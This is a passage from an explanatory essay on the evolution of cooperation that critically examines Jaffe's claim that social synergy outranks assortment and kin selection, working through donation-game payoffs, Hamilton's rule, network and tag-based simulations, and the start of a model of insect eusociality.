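# Social synergy, assortment and kin selection as drivers of cooperation: what repeated Prisoner's Dilemma models and economic studies show

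## The three explanations and the claim that synergy comes first

In evolutionary biology and economics, cooperation is behaviour that benefits another individual, often at some disadvantage to the one that helps. Bacteria release enzymes that their neighbours also use, worker bees raise the queen's larvae, and employees divide up a firm's work. Such behaviour is hard to explain because an individual who accepts help and gives none would seem to do best, and natural selection should favour such individuals until no helpers remain.

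Kin selection, assortment and social synergy are three of the many explanations for cooperation, and they overlap a good deal. Under kin selection, helping spreads because it benefits relatives, who tend to carry the same genes as the helper. Assortment is broader and means that cooperators meet other cooperators more often than they would by chance, for whatever reason. Social synergy is a loose name for the gains from cooperating. In *Extended inclusive fitness theory* (2016), Klaus Jaffe, of the Universidad Simón Bolívar in Caracas, ranks synergy first, assortment second and kinship third. How meaningful the ranking is depends on how the three terms are defined, and a small game makes them fairly easy to define.

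### The donation game

The Prisoner's Dilemma is a game for two players, each of whom either cooperates or defects. Each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, yet both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Its simplest version is the donation game, in which a cooperator pays a cost c to give the partner a benefit b. With b = 10 and c = 4, a player earns:

| | Partner cooperates | Partner defects |
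|---|---|---|
| **Player cooperates** | 6 | −4 |
| **Player defects** | 10 | 0 |

Defection earns 4 units more in either column, because a defector avoids the cost and the partner's choice stays the same. Under random pairing, if a fraction p of the population cooperates, a cooperator earns 10p − 4 on average and a defector earns 10p. The gap is 4 whatever the value of p, so cooperators disappear and the population's average earnings, 6p, fall to zero.

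In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, cooperation can earn more than defection because the same two players meet over many rounds and can respond to what the other did. A player using the tit-for-tat strategy cooperates in the first round and then copies the partner's last move. Over ten rounds, two tit-for-tat players earn 60 each, while a player who always defects against a tit-for-tat partner earns only 10, all of it in the first round. Defection therefore earns less than tit-for-tat in a population of tit-for-tat players. It still earns more in a population of defectors, where a lone tit-for-tat player loses 4 units in the first round with every new partner and never earns them back.

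### Kinship as one source of assortment

Hamilton's rule, which the British biologist W. D. Hamilton published in 1964, gives the condition under which helping spreads even in a single meeting:

rb > c

Here r is relatedness, meaning how much more likely the recipient is than a random member of the population to carry the same gene. It is 1/2 for full siblings and 1/8 for cousins. When b = 10 and c = 4, the rule requires r to exceed 0.4. Helping a full sibling satisfies the rule, since half of 10 is 5, which is more than the cost of 4. Helping a cousin is worth only 1.25, and would satisfy the rule only if the benefit were more than eight times the cost.

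In *The inclusive fitness controversy*, the philosopher Jonathan Birch (2017) criticizes writers for confusing kin selection, Hamilton's rule and inclusive fitness. He treats kin selection as a process of natural selection in which interactions between genetic relatives affect the direction of change. Hamilton's rule is a mathematical condition, and its most general form covers cases without any kinship. Inclusive fitness is a quantity that belongs to an individual. To calculate it, Hamilton took the number of adult offspring an animal produces, removed the effects of others' help or harm, and added the animal's own effects on others' offspring, each weighted by relatedness. If an animal gives up 4 units so that a full sibling gains 10, its inclusive fitness changes by −4 + 5 = 1. The same act toward a cousin changes it by −2.75.

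Hamilton's rule can be derived without assuming that cooperators are related. Suppose that each player meets its own type with probability r and otherwise meets a random member of the population, in which a fraction p are cooperators. A cooperator then finds a cooperating partner with probability r + (1 − r)p, and a defector finds one with probability (1 − r)p. The difference is r for any value of p. Cooperators therefore receive 10r more in help than defectors do but lose 4 by helping, so they spread when 10r exceeds 4, which is Hamilton's rule again. Siblings growing up in one nest can produce such an r, but Birch lists other causes: offspring that do not disperse far, a shared preference for some habitat, genes that move between microbes, and the "greenbeard", a visible marker by which helpers recognise one another. The cause can affect how stable the cooperation is, since a defector may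 be able to acquire a marker but cannot so easily become a cooperator's sibling.

Hamilton came to share this view. In a 1975 essay, partly reproduced on the blog Histories of Ecology (2011), he called kinship "just one way of getting positive regression of genotype in the recipient", where "positive regression" means a statistical tendency for helpers' genes to turn up in those they help. He added that inclusive fitness was therefore a more general idea than kin selection.

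Fletcher and Doebeli (2008), in *A simple and general explanation for the evolution of altruism*, go further and also drop the requirement of a shared gene. They consider groups in which each cooperator contributes to a common pot that all members share equally. Defectors do better than cooperators within any mixed group, but cooperators can still do better across the whole population if the average cooperator has enough more cooperating companions than the average defector has. Any benefit larger than the cost is enough when cooperators group only with cooperators, while no benefit is enough when every group contains exactly one cooperator. The calculation counts the help a carrier of a cooperative gene receives, whoever gives it. Fletcher and Doebeli illustrate this with imaginary bacteria in which two unrelated genes can each switch on the same costly, shared enzyme. Carriers of one gene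 could then prosper on enzyme made by carriers of the other, with no help passing between carriers of the same gene.

Kinship is one source of assortment, so the two are hardly competing explanations. Two siblings who help each other are an assorted pair, and finding a strong effect of assortment does not show that the effect of kinship is weak. A fair test would compare kinship with another source of assortment, such as markers or partner choice, at the same r.

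The biologist David Queller, in a chapter of *In the Light of Evolution* (2011), uses the term "kith selection" for social effects that feed back on the actor's own fitness through a partner, who need not be a relative or carry the same trait. Mutualism, in which both partners gain, is the obvious example. In such cases, synergy might explain cooperation that assortment does not.

### Three meanings of synergy

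Dictionaries define synergy as a combined effect greater than the sum of the separate effects. Jaffe (2017), in *The thermodynamic roots of synergy and its impact on society*, expresses this as a number, s, which exceeds 1 when two forces together yield more than they would in isolation. Research on cooperation uses the word more loosely, for at least three quantities that affect the payoff table quite differently.

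**A high benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c)** is the meaning of "synergy" in the simulation behind the ranking. *Relative importance of social synergy, assortation and networks in the evolution* (Montoreano and Jaffe, 2013) kept the benefit fixed and varied the cost. In the table above, b/c is 2.5. Two cooperators create 20 units at a cost of 8, a gain that is exactly the sum of two separate gifts. If the cost falls to 1, the ratio rises to 10 and each cooperator in a pair earns 9. The game is still a Prisoner's Dilemma, because a defector who meets a cooperator earns 10. But the higher ratio lowers the relatedness required by Hamilton's rule from 0.4 to 0.1, so even cousins would be related closely enough.

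A high ratio does not require new wealth either. Jaffe repeats an example in which a rich donor gives a poor person a blanket. The recipient gains far more comfort than the donor loses, but the number of blankets stays the same. If the donor had instead given away a sewing machine that was only an ornament in their house, and the recipient had used it to make blankets for sale, wealth would have grown too.

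With an **interaction benefit (d)**, each player receives an extra payoff d when both cooperate, beyond the sum of their separate contributions. The upper left cell of the table becomes 6 + d, and the other three cells stay the same. At d = 3, two cooperators earn 9 each, but defecting on a cooperator still earns 10, so defecting remains the best choice. Once d exceeds the cost, the best choice depends on what the partner does. At d = 5, mutual cooperation earns each player 11, so a player does best to cooperate if the partner cooperates and to defect if the partner defects. Game theorists call this a stag hunt.

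The biologist John Maynard Smith, who coined the term "kin selection", built a similar model and called the process synergistic selection. Corning and Szathmáry (2015) reproduce his numbers. Each individual starts with a fitness of 2, and helping lowers the helper's fitness by 1 and raises the partner's by 2. Without a bonus for joint cooperation, two cooperators reach 3 each, while a defector who exploits a cooperator reaches 4. A bonus of 2 raises the cooperators to 5 each, more than a defector gains by exploiting one. But a lone cooperator among defectors has a fitness of 1 against their 2, with or without the bonus.

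An interaction benefit is also hard to assign to any one individual's inclusive fitness. Birch points out that inclusive fitness, as a property of one individual, requires that the effects of different actors simply add up. An extra payoff that exists only when two individuals act together belongs to neither of them alone. The mathematician Benjamin Allen (2025) raises a broader doubt in *Evolutionary Biology*. Real cooperation often involves several individuals whose contributions combine in complicated ways, and he considers it an open question whether one b and one c can ever describe it.

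Specialisation and economies of scale can both increase a group's total gains. The standard example of specialisation is Adam Smith's pin factory, where ten workers who divided the tasks made more than 48,000 pins a day. Smith thought that each would probably have made fewer than 20 alone. By that estimate, the division of labour multiplied output at least 240 times. With economies of scale, a larger group produces more per head. Jaffe's biological example is a pair of wasp mothers who take equal turns guarding their joint brood, so that it is never unprotected.

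A total of this sort leaves out what a shirker would earn, which is the number that matters most for the dilemma. When two people row across a river with a pair of oars each, either can slack while the other pulls the boat along. If they instead have one oar each, on opposite sides, the boat goes in circles when either slacks. Both crews cross if both members row, so the total gain from cooperating can be the same, but only the rowers with two oars each have a reason to cheat. The output of a city or a firm is therefore weak evidence about what keeps its members cooperating, unless someone has also measured the payoff from defecting.

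Jaffe's 2016 paper uses all of these meanings. He defines social synergy as the process by which emergent properties arise through social interactions, and elsewhere equates it with non-additive benefits. He also treats cost-benefit ratios as a possible sign of synergy and attributes much of it to the division of labour.

### Jaffe's ranking and his theory

Near the end of the paper, Jaffe concludes from empirical studies in economics that synergy probably does more than anything else to make cooperation evolve. He considers assortment and genetic relatedness "neither necessary nor sufficient" for this. He then reports that the simulation with Montoreano led to the same conclusion for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, that synergy matters more than assortment, which matters more than kin selection. Ranking assortment above kin selection goes beyond the earlier paper. Montoreano and Jaffe had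 placed the cost-benefit balance first, assortment including kin selection second, and the shape of the social network third, so they did not rank kinship separately.

The framework around the ranking is the Extended Inclusive Fitness Theory. Jaffe divides an individual's fitness into three components: i, its ability to survive; s, its success in mating and reproduction; and o, the effects of other individuals. He first writes the social component as

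o = f(k, a, e)

where k stands for kinship, a for assortment and e for social synergy or economic considerations. Preferring kin is a specific kind of assortment, he then observes, so k can go:

o = f(a, e)

He keeps the form of Hamilton's rule, c < rb, but makes r a function of the same two variables, r = f(a, e). To apply the scheme to economics, he allows agents to be firms as well as organisms, defines reproduction to include the spread of ideas and knowledge, and argues that economic utility must have the same structure as biological fitness because natural selection produced both.

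Jaffe never specifies f, but the ranking depends on it. If a and e multiply each other, cooperation fails whenever either is zero, and neither comes first. If they add, a large enough amount of one makes up for the lack of the other. The theory doesn't establish which of these is right. It is also unclear which term should include the gains from cooperation. Hamilton's rule already counts them in b, and in Jaffe's version synergy enters a second time through r. Anyone testing the formula would first have to decide which gains to count in b and which in r.

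Ranking assortment second and kinship third is also awkward, because Jaffe had already included kinship in assortment when he simplified the formula. If the components of assortment all work in the same direction, assortment can hardly matter less than kinship, so this part of the ranking is close to true by definition.

Jaffe presents the paper as a synthesis meant to let biologists and economists use each other's tools, and writes at the outset that it "does not pretend to present novel facts nor brand new theory". Its case therefore depends mainly on the simulation and the economic data.

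Jaffe's clearest biological example is the partnership between ants and butterflies. The two cannot exchange genes, so he concludes that synergy must be the driving force. The example rules out kinship between the partners but not assortment, because a gene for helping can be associated with help from another species just as it can with help from its own. Jaffe himself notes that stable farming partnerships between ants and the species they tend often involve little dispersal, and that parent colonies often pass the tended species directly to offspring colonies. Those arrangements keep the same lineages together for generations, which is assortment in Fletcher and Doebeli's sense.

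### Corning's synergism hypothesis

Like Jaffe, Peter Corning puts synergy at the centre. Since 1983 he has argued for the synergism hypothesis, that the combined effects of cooperation, which the parts could not achieve alone, cause cooperation and the growth of complexity in evolution. Corning (2013), in *Rotating the Necker Cube*, describes kinship as an enabler and synergies as the drivers. He supports this with the many partnerships between species, such as lichens, which join fungi with algae or bacteria, and the partnership between cattle and the microbes that digest cellulose for them.

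Corning's paper, to which Jaffe refers his readers, also contains the phrase "neither necessary nor sufficient", but Corning applies it only to genetic relatedness, and lichens are enough to establish that claim. Jaffe makes a much stronger claim by extending the phrase to assortment, and the donation game shows where it fails. Assortment is not sufficient in that game, since even at r = 1 nobody gains from an act whose cost exceeds its benefit. But it is necessary in a single meeting without an interaction benefit, because at r = 0 no value of b satisfies rb > c. Jaffe's claim holds only if the interaction benefit d exceeds the cost or some other feature, such as repetition, makes cooperation advantageous.

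Corning deliberately defines synergy broadly. Two hyenas that bring down prey neither could catch alone count as synergistic, and so does any division of labour that saves effort. He rejects the suggestion that the term should exclude additive gains. But if synergy includes every benefit that requires cooperation, then "no cooperation without synergy" means little more than that cooperation has to be worth its cost. A defender of kin selection would agree, since Hamilton's rule already includes the benefit, b. Corning and Szathmáry seem to accept something like this. They regard their theory as compatible with kin selection and write that synergy may be necessary for cooperation but is "obviously not sufficient", because groups also have to coordinate their members and deal with cheats. They give synergy a leading causal role but do not claim that it outranks assortment on any measured scale.

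### What a ranking has to specify

The claim that synergy matters more than assortment needs a definition of synergy, because the term can mean different things. A rise in the benefit-to-cost ratio (b/c) leaves the donation game a Prisoner's Dilemma. An extra benefit from mutual cooperation turns it into a stag hunt if that benefit exceeds the cost of cooperating. A gain in total output can occur in either game.

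The scale of comparison is just as important. Hamilton's rule multiplies relatedness (r) by benefit (b), so with r = 0.25 and b = 10, doubling either one raises the product from 2.5 to 5, which exceeds a cost (c) of 4. Neither comes first when they are compared by proportional change. Comparing them by range gives b/c an advantage, because it has no upper limit and r cannot exceed 1. An experimenter who varies b/c tenfold and relatedness by a fifth will probably find that b/c matters more, and could reverse the result by swapping the ranges.

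The answer can also depend on whether cooperation has to spread when almost everybody defects or persist once it is common. In the donation game with an interaction benefit of 5 and random pairing, cooperators earn more than defectors only when they make up over 80 per cent of the population. Above that level synergy sustains cooperation without any assortment, but below it cooperators decline, and the first few lose 4 units in almost every meeting. They can spread from rarity only if r exceeds 4/15, or about 0.27. This threshold is lower than the 0.4 required without the interaction benefit, and full siblings would exceed it, but synergy of this size does not remove the need for assortment.

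## The simulation that produced the ranking

Earlier researchers had studied the explanations for cooperation in different games with different assumptions, so the explanations were hard to compare. Montoreano and Jaffe therefore put costs, tags and networks into a single simulation. Their results give good evidence that tags mattered more than the shape of the network. They give much weaker evidence that synergy mattered more than assortment, and no evidence on whether assortment matters more than kinship.

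### How the simulation works

The program places 10,000 agents at random on a network, and each agent plays a donation game with a fixed benefit b of 10 against its neighbours. After all the pairs have played, the program adds up each agent's gains and losses, compares neighbours' totals, and replaces lower scorers with copies of higher scorers. It repeats this cycle up to 500 times.

Montoreano and Jaffe varied the cost from 1 to 10, which lowered b/c from 10 to 1, and varied the starting share of cooperators from 1 to 100 per cent. Agents occupied either a square grid, with four or eight neighbours each, or a random network, with four neighbours on average. In a sparser version of the grid, each agent picked one of its four neighbours at random in each cycle and met only that one. In other versions, agents had an 80 per cent chance of also meeting a neighbour's neighbour. Running these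 versions with and without tags made 12 combinations, and each combination ran 20 times at every cost and starting share.

The tags come from a model by Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod. *A Minimal Model for Tag-based Cooperation* explains that cooperation in this model depends on similarity instead of reciprocity. Each agent has a random tag between 0 and 1 and a tolerance T, and it helps a neighbour only if their tags differ by less than T. An agent with a tag of 0.40 and a tolerance of 0.05 helps neighbours whose tags lie between 0.35 and 0.45. Non-cooperators have a tolerance of zero and help nobody.

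Montoreano and Jaffe describe the tag as a way to tell cooperators from non-cooperators, but it only shows whether two agents have similar tags. A defector with a tag of 0.42 would get help from the agent above just as a cooperator would. The tags probably work because successful agents pass on their tag together with their tolerance. A successful cooperator soon has neighbours with its own tag, who help it in return, while most of the defectors nearby have other tags and get no help.

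Tags also reduce cooperators' losses. On the four-neighbour grid at c = 9, a cooperator with two matching neighbours and two defecting neighbours with other tags helps only the first two. It receives 20 and loses 18, for a net payoff of 2, which is more than a defector gets when nobody helps it. Without tags, it would help all four neighbours and have a net payoff of −16.

### Why clusters matter

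In a sample run without tags, at a cost of 1, 13 per cent of the agents on a grid started as cooperators. Isolated cooperators disappeared within one cycle. Groups of neighbouring cooperators then expanded until nearly the whole population cooperated.

If each agent on a four-neighbour grid copies its best-scoring neighbour, cooperation can spread from a block of cooperators but not from a lone one. A lone cooperator loses c for each neighbour it helps, or 4c in total, and receives nothing, while each neighbour gains 10. In a two-by-two block, each cooperator has two cooperating neighbours, so it receives 20 and loses 4c. A defector beside the block touches one cooperator and receives 10. The block therefore expands if 20 − 4c is more than 10, which is true when c is below 2.5.

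Such blocks are rare when cooperators are rare. At a starting share of 13 per cent, a random grid of 10,000 agents contains about three of them. At 1 per cent, only about one grid in 10,000 contains any. This is probably a large part of why populations that started with few cooperators often lost them all.

On the grid at c = 1, however, starting with around 80 per cent cooperators led to a lower final share of cooperators than starting with around 20 per cent. Montoreano and Jaffe attribute this to isolated defectors spreading into cooperative areas, which is consistent with the payoffs. A lone defector among cooperators receives 40, while even a cooperator with four cooperating neighbours receives only 36, so the defector's neighbours copy it.

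### The results and the figure of 4.5

The table gives the highest cost at which cooperators made up at least half of the final population, for starting shares of 25 and 50 per cent.

| Network | No tags, 25% | No tags, 50% | Tags, 25% | Tags, 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Grid, one of four neighbours per cycle** | 0 | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| **Grid, four neighbours** | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| **Grid, eight neighbours** | 2 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
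| **Grid, four neighbours and some second neighbours** | 1 | 1 | 9 | 9 |
| **Random network, four neighbours on average** | 1 | 2 | 9 | 9 |
| **Random network with some second neighbours** | 1 | 2 | 8 | 9 |

Montoreano and Jaffe treat the 25 per cent start as a test of whether cooperators can invade and the 50 per cent start as a test of whether they can persist. But cooperators are already common at a quarter of the population, so neither column measures whether they can invade when rare.

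Tags made a large difference to the limit in almost every setting. Without tags, changing the network moved the limit by no more than 2. Montoreano and Jaffe summarise the effect of tags using the random network at the 50 per cent start, where the limit is 9 with tags and 2 without. They conclude that assortment made cooperation about 4.5 times as robust.

This figure is rather fragile, since the same two networks give a ratio of 9 at the 25 per cent start. The limits are also whole numbers, so the true ones presumably lie between 2 and 3 without tags and between 9 and 10 with them, which puts the ratio between 3 and 5. The ratio could hardly have been higher, because 9 is the highest whole-number cost below the benefit.

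The threshold for success is also easy to meet when cooperators start at 50 per cent, because they only have to keep their original share. This may explain the odd result for the sparse grid with tags, where the limit jumps from 0 to 9 between the two starting shares. If agents rarely met anyone with a matching tag, there would have been little help and little to make either type displace the other.

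The number of cooperators is also a poor measure of how much agents cooperate. In the tagged runs, an agent counts as a cooperator if its tolerance is above zero. An agent with a tolerance of 0.01 would help only about one in fifty agents with random tags, yet it would count as much as an agent that helped all its neighbours. A tagged population with a majority of cooperators could therefore contain less helping than an untagged one.

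### The authors' reasons for putting synergy first

Montoreano and Jaffe calculate no figure for synergy to compare with the 4.5. They call the tag's effect the greatest when they present the results, but in the discussion they rank economic conditions first and tags second. They give as their reason that every setting had some economic condition under which cooperation could evolve.

The sparse grid without tags is an exception in their own table. Cooperators did not reach a majority there at any cost tested, even at a b/c of 10. An entry of 0 could mean that cooperation would survive if helping were free, but then there would be no dilemma.

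The failure probably occurred because each agent met only one neighbour per cycle. If an agent's score comes from a single meeting at c = 1, a defector that meets a cooperator scores 10, while a cooperator scores at most 9. Cooperators inside a cluster lose the advantage they have on the ordinary grid, where they receive help from several neighbours at once.

Even without this exception, the argument would show only that a low enough cost makes cooperation possible. Ranking cost above tags requires comparing the effect of a given change in cost with that of a given change in assortment. Montoreano and Jaffe tested ten values of the cost but only switched the tags on or off. They did not measure how much more often cooperators received help than defectors did, so r is unknown for both the tagged and untagged runs.

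The choice of costs can produce almost any ranking. Here are the numbers of network settings, out of six, in which cooperators finished with a majority after a 50 per cent start, assuming that a setting which tolerates one cost also tolerates lower ones:

| | c = 5 | c = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| **No tags** | 0 | 5 |
| **Tags** | 6 | 6 |

Lowering the cost (c) from 5 to 1 rescues cooperation in five of the six settings without tags, but in none with tags, because cooperation already survives in all six at c = 5. Adding tags rescues cooperation in all six settings at c = 5 but in only one at c = 1. Between costs of 5 and 9, only the tags affect the outcome. Between 9 and 11, the cost determines the outcome in the tagged runs, because cooperators never ended up in the majority when the cost exceeded the benefit.

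*Perception without Self-Matching in Conditional Tag Based Cooperation* (2011) reports another spatial simulation in which the importance of tags depended on the cost, as it did for Montoreano and Jaffe. When the cost was below a quarter of the benefit, cooperation was high and distinguishable tags added little. When it was between a quarter and a half of the benefit, more tags meant more cooperation. Above a half, cooperation disappeared except with eight tags, when it was high on average but very variable.

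### How much synergy the simulation contains

Montoreano and Jaffe apply the term "synergy" to a high benefit-to-cost ratio alone, with no interaction benefit for mutual cooperation. Jaffe equates social synergy with non-additive benefits, and by that definition the simulation contains no synergy.

The distinction matters for punishment, which Montoreano and Jaffe treat as equivalent to a high b/c. At c = 4, defecting yields 4 more than cooperating however large b is, but with a fine of 5 for defecting, cooperating yields 1 more. Punishment can remove the dilemma, but raising b/c cannot while c is above zero, so evidence that punishment works is not evidence that a high b/c would.

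### Assortment in the runs without tags

Even the runs without tags contain a good deal of assortment. When a cooperator outscores a neighbour, its copy appears next door, and after a few cycles cooperators live mostly beside other cooperators. *A minimal model for the emergence of cooperation in randomly growing networks* (2016) gives the same explanation for the cooperation that Nowak and May found on a grid in 1992. The rules of the grid are the same for every player, and cooperators do well because they end up in groups.

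Ohtsuki, Hauert and colleagues (2006), in *A simple rule for the evolution of cooperation on graphs*, worked out how much this clustering helps. They found that selection favours cooperation if

b/c > k

where k is the number of neighbours. In their main model, a random agent dies and its neighbours compete for the empty place, each with a chance proportional to its fitness. Suppose that a cooperator and a defector are competing. Each has k − 1 other neighbours, and the cooperator has on average one more cooperator among them than the defector has. This brings it one extra benefit b, but it also pays c for each of its k neighbours. It therefore comes out ahead if b is greater than kc.

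One extra cooperator among k − 1 neighbours is assortment. Its measure is r, the difference between a cooperator's and a defector's chance of having a cooperating partner. With four neighbours (k = 4), r is 1/3. The network rule requires a b/c above 4, rather than the 3 that Hamilton's rule would seem to require, because the cooperator also bore the cost of helping the agent that died, while both competitors received the same from that agent.

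Lehmann, Keller and Sumpter (2007), in *The evolution of helping and harming on graphs*, derived the same rule from kin selection theory. When offspring settle only next to their parents, neighbours are relatives in the sense that they are more likely than random members of the population to have inherited their strategy from a recent common ancestor. The calculation must also account for competition, since helping a neighbour strengthens a rival for the next empty place. The b and c of the network model therefore differ from the fitness effects in Hamilton's rule, and *Cyclical Altruism* disputes that 1/k is simply a measure of relatedness.

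On the four-neighbour grid, the results of Montoreano and Jaffe fit the rule. With b = 10, the rule requires b/c to be above 4, so the cost must be below 2.5, and cooperation survived at a cost of 2 but not 3. The results fit less well on the eight-neighbour grid. The table shows the highest whole-number cost that each rule allows. It includes a second rule from Ohtsuki and colleagues, for agents that either keep their own strategy or imitate a neighbour, again with chances proportional to fitness.

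| | Four neighbours | Eight neighbours |
|---|---|---|
| **Death and replacement, b/c > k** | 2 | 1 |
| **Imitation, b/c > k + 2** | 1 | None |
| **Montoreano and Jaffe's grids without tags** | 2 | 2 |

The agreement for four neighbours is probably partly luck. Montoreano and Jaffe's agents take their own score into account, as in the imitation model, but that model predicts a limit of 1. The agents' copying is also far less random. Ohtsuki and colleagues assume weak selection, where the game only slightly affects fitness, and ask whether a single cooperator is more likely to take over the population than a neutral newcomer. Montoreano and Jaffe use strong selection and start with thousands of cooperators.

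Copying the best-scoring neighbour can also account for the limit on the eight-neighbour grid. In a three-by-three block of cooperators, the one in the middle of a side has five cooperating neighbours and earns 50 − 8c. The defector facing it has three cooperating neighbours and earns 30. The block can grow if c is below 2.5, the same limit as for the two-by-two block with four neighbours. So doubling the number of neighbours does not always halve the highest cost at which cooperation can spread, although it does under the rule for weak selection.

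How agents copy one another generally has a large effect on cooperation. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008), in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation*, simulated many games on grids and random networks under several copying rules. Grids clearly promoted cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma when each agent copied its best-scoring neighbour, but the benefit practically disappeared under the other rules, which involve chance. Ohtsuki and colleagues also found that selection never favours cooperation when agents reproduce in proportion to fitness and each offspring replaces a random neighbour. A b/c of 5 that sustains cooperation on Montoreano and Jaffe's grid could therefore fail to do so on the same grid with a different copying rule.

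It was reasonable for Montoreano and Jaffe to use simulation. The review *The mathematical journey of spatial reciprocity* (Wang, Li and Szolnoki, 2026) notes that the usual derivation of b/c > k assumes weak selection, an infinite population, the same number of neighbours for every agent and no triangles (no two neighbours of an agent are neighbours of each other). The eight-neighbour grid has many triangles. Newer methods can handle triangles and finite populations exactly, but most still need weak selection. Under strong selection, the calculations quickly become unmanageable except on special networks such as stars, so simulation is the practical choice.

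### Kinship and repetition

None of the 12 combinations isolates kinship, so no comparison supports Jaffe's later statement that the simulation places assortment above kin selection. Montoreano and Jaffe use tags to represent every kind of assortment, including kinship. But the grids keep relatives together even without tags, because every copy settles beside its original. Comparing tags with networks therefore partly compares two sources of assortment, one of which is close to kin selection.

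The game is also repeated only in a weak sense. Agents have fixed strategies and no memory, so unlike tit-for-tat players, they cannot stop helping a neighbour who has never helped them. An untagged cooperator gives up points every time until a copy of a better-scoring neighbour replaces it. Repetition gives clusters time to form, but the simulation provides no evidence about reciprocity, which is the usual reason for studying the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

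### The best case for the authors

Montoreano and Jaffe have a better argument than the one from their table. Costs above 10 never produced a majority of cooperators in any setting, even with tags. The abstract calls the balance of costs and benefits the "primary constraint" on cooperation, which is true in that the benefit b must exceed the cost c everywhere. Tags look dispensable by comparison, because cooperation survived without them in five of the six network settings when costs were low.

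But every run also had local copying, which produces assortment even without tags. Testing synergy without assortment would require agents to meet random members of the population and their copies to settle anywhere. Lehmann and colleagues calculated that relatedness in such a population falls to zero and that selection opposes costly helping however large the benefit, as in the donation game under random pairing. Cooperators would therefore disappear even with a benefit-to-cost ratio of 10, the most favourable that Montoreano and Jaffe tested.

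## Other simulations that vary synergy, assortment and kinship

Jaffe had already put economics ahead of genetics in 2001, twelve years before the simulation with Montoreano. He simulated animals that could share the care of their young, and varied the payoffs using tables from different evolutionary games. The animals mated either at random or assortatively, with similar individuals preferring one another. The species was either diploid, with two copies of each gene in both sexes, or haplodiploid, like ants, bees and wasps, whose males develop from unfertilised eggs and carry only one copy.

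Cooperation was most likely to emerge when care benefited the young much more than it harmed the parents, and when synergy made joint care better than selfish behaviour. Haplodiploidy and assortative mating also helped by letting genes for cooperation take over the population under less favourable payoffs. But cooperation always appeared when it brought much higher fitness than the alternatives, and Jaffe concluded that economic considerations matter more than genetic ones.

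That conclusion compares very large gains with a fairly small genetic change. A haplodiploid female is more closely related to her sisters than a diploid female is (r = 3/4 instead of 1/2), but less closely related to her brothers (1/4). Her average relatedness to a brood with equal numbers of each is therefore 1/2, the same as in diploids. Haplodiploidy may instead have helped because a male with only one copy of a gene always shows its effects, so selection can act on a rare gene at once. Since the behaviour was parental care, the animals presumably helped their own young in every version, so kinship was never absent.

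Jaffe's two wasp mothers, who take turns guarding a joint brood, show how a large gain from cooperation can make kinship between partners unnecessary. If a wasp has to spend half her time looking for food and nests alone, her brood is unprotected half the time. If two mothers share a nest and alternate, one is always on guard, and neither guards more than she would alone. A mother who stops guarding deprives her young of as many hours of protection as she would in her own nest. So if each hour of protection is worth about the same, and guarding is worth the effort for a lone mother, it is also worth it in the shared nest, even with an unrelated partner. The dilemma would return if half-time protection were nearly as good as full-time, because each mother could then leave the guarding to the other at little risk.

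### Division of labour in a simulated market

Jaffe later simulated economies with a program called Sociodynamica. In 2002 he used it to study how altruism affects a society's total wealth, though we cannot tell from total wealth alone whether altruists earn more than their neighbours. *Visualizing the Invisible Hand of Markets* (2014) describes a market in which division of labour greatly increased wealth and survival. In *Agent based simulations visualize Adam Smith's invisible hand* (2015), he simplified this market to find out where the gains came from.

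The simplified market has 500 immobile agents, scattered at random over a landscape with a large patch of food and a small patch of minerals. Every agent uses up a little of both goods in each time step and dies when either runs out. A new agent with random properties then replaces it. In one version, all agents are generalists, who can collect and trade both goods. In another, farmers collect only food, miners collect only minerals, and the two sell to each other. A third version adds traders, who collect nothing. The table gives the average age of the agents after 200 time steps.

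| | Generalists | Farmers and miners | Farmers, miners and traders |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Separate patches** | 11 | 87 | 69 |
| **Overlapping patches** | 197 | 198 | 176 |

With separate patches, farmers and miners reached nearly eight times the average age of generalists. This advantage disappeared when the two patches overlapped completely. Jaffe infers that division of labour creates synergy only if the environment is heterogeneous, the agents' tasks complement each other, and the agents can coordinate.

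A ceiling on age weakens the second row as evidence for this. No agent could be older than 200 after 200 steps, and generalists averaged 197, so specialists had almost nothing to gain. A measure without a ceiling, such as accumulated wealth, might still have shown an advantage. The first row also mixes two changes. Generalists sold any excess to any agent willing to buy it, while farmers and miners sold only to agents who needed their product. Some of the gain may therefore have come from better matching of buyers and sellers.

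Agents also could not cheat in this market. They could not take a miner's minerals and keep their own food, so the simulation measures how much cooperation benefits those who cooperate, but not what a defector would earn. Successful agents did not leave copies of themselves either, so the simulation cannot show whether cooperation would spread.

### Tags without a network

In *Evolution of cooperation without reciprocity*, Riolo, Cohen and Axelrod (2001) let agents meet at random. Montoreano and Jaffe borrowed their tags from this model. Random meeting removes an important source of assortment, because copies of a cooperator no longer end up next to it. Agents also have no memory of past encounters, so cooperation depends entirely on the tags and tolerances that successful agents pass on.

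Roberts and Sherratt objected in 2002 that agents with identical tags had to help each other. An agent helped when the difference between its tag and the other agent's was no greater than its tolerance, and tolerance could not fall below zero. Even an agent with zero tolerance therefore helped agents with the same tag, and the model excluded any more selfish agent.

The model leaves out agents that accept help from others with the same tag but give none, so it assumes part of the cooperation it is supposed to explain. In a group where every agent has the tag 0.42 and gives and receives help once, with b = 10 and c = 4, each agent earns 6. A newcomer with the same tag that accepted help and gave none would earn 10, and its copies would spread through the group. Cooperation would then probably last only if new groups with new tags formed faster than these non-helpers could take over the old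 ones.

Montoreano and Jaffe's version avoids this problem because agents with zero tolerance help nobody. But it also puts the agents back on a network, where copies settle next to their originals. So neither simulation shows that tags alone can sustain cooperation among agents who are free to refuse to help.

Tag similarity also partly reflects kinship. Two random numbers between 0 and 1 almost never match, so agents with exactly the same tag have nearly always inherited it from a common ancestor. A very intolerant agent is in effect helping its close relatives, and a more tolerant one probably also helps some more distant ones.

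### The dispute over insect colonies

Ants, termites and some bees and wasps are eusocial, meaning that some colony members give up most or all of their own reproduction to raise the young of others. Eusociality is a better test of the ranking because researchers have varied both the gains and the relatedness within one set of equations.

Nowak, Tarnita and Wilson, in *The evolution of eusociality* (2010), proposed the original model as an alternative to inclusive fitness theory. In its simplest form, insects reproduce without sex. A solitary female has offspring at a rate b₀ and dies at a rate d₀, and her daughters leave the nest. A mutation makes each daughter stay with probability q and work for her mother instead of breeding. Once the colony reaches a size of m, counting the queen, her birth rate rises to b and her death rate falls to d. The mutation can spread only if

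b > k(b₀ − d₀ + d)

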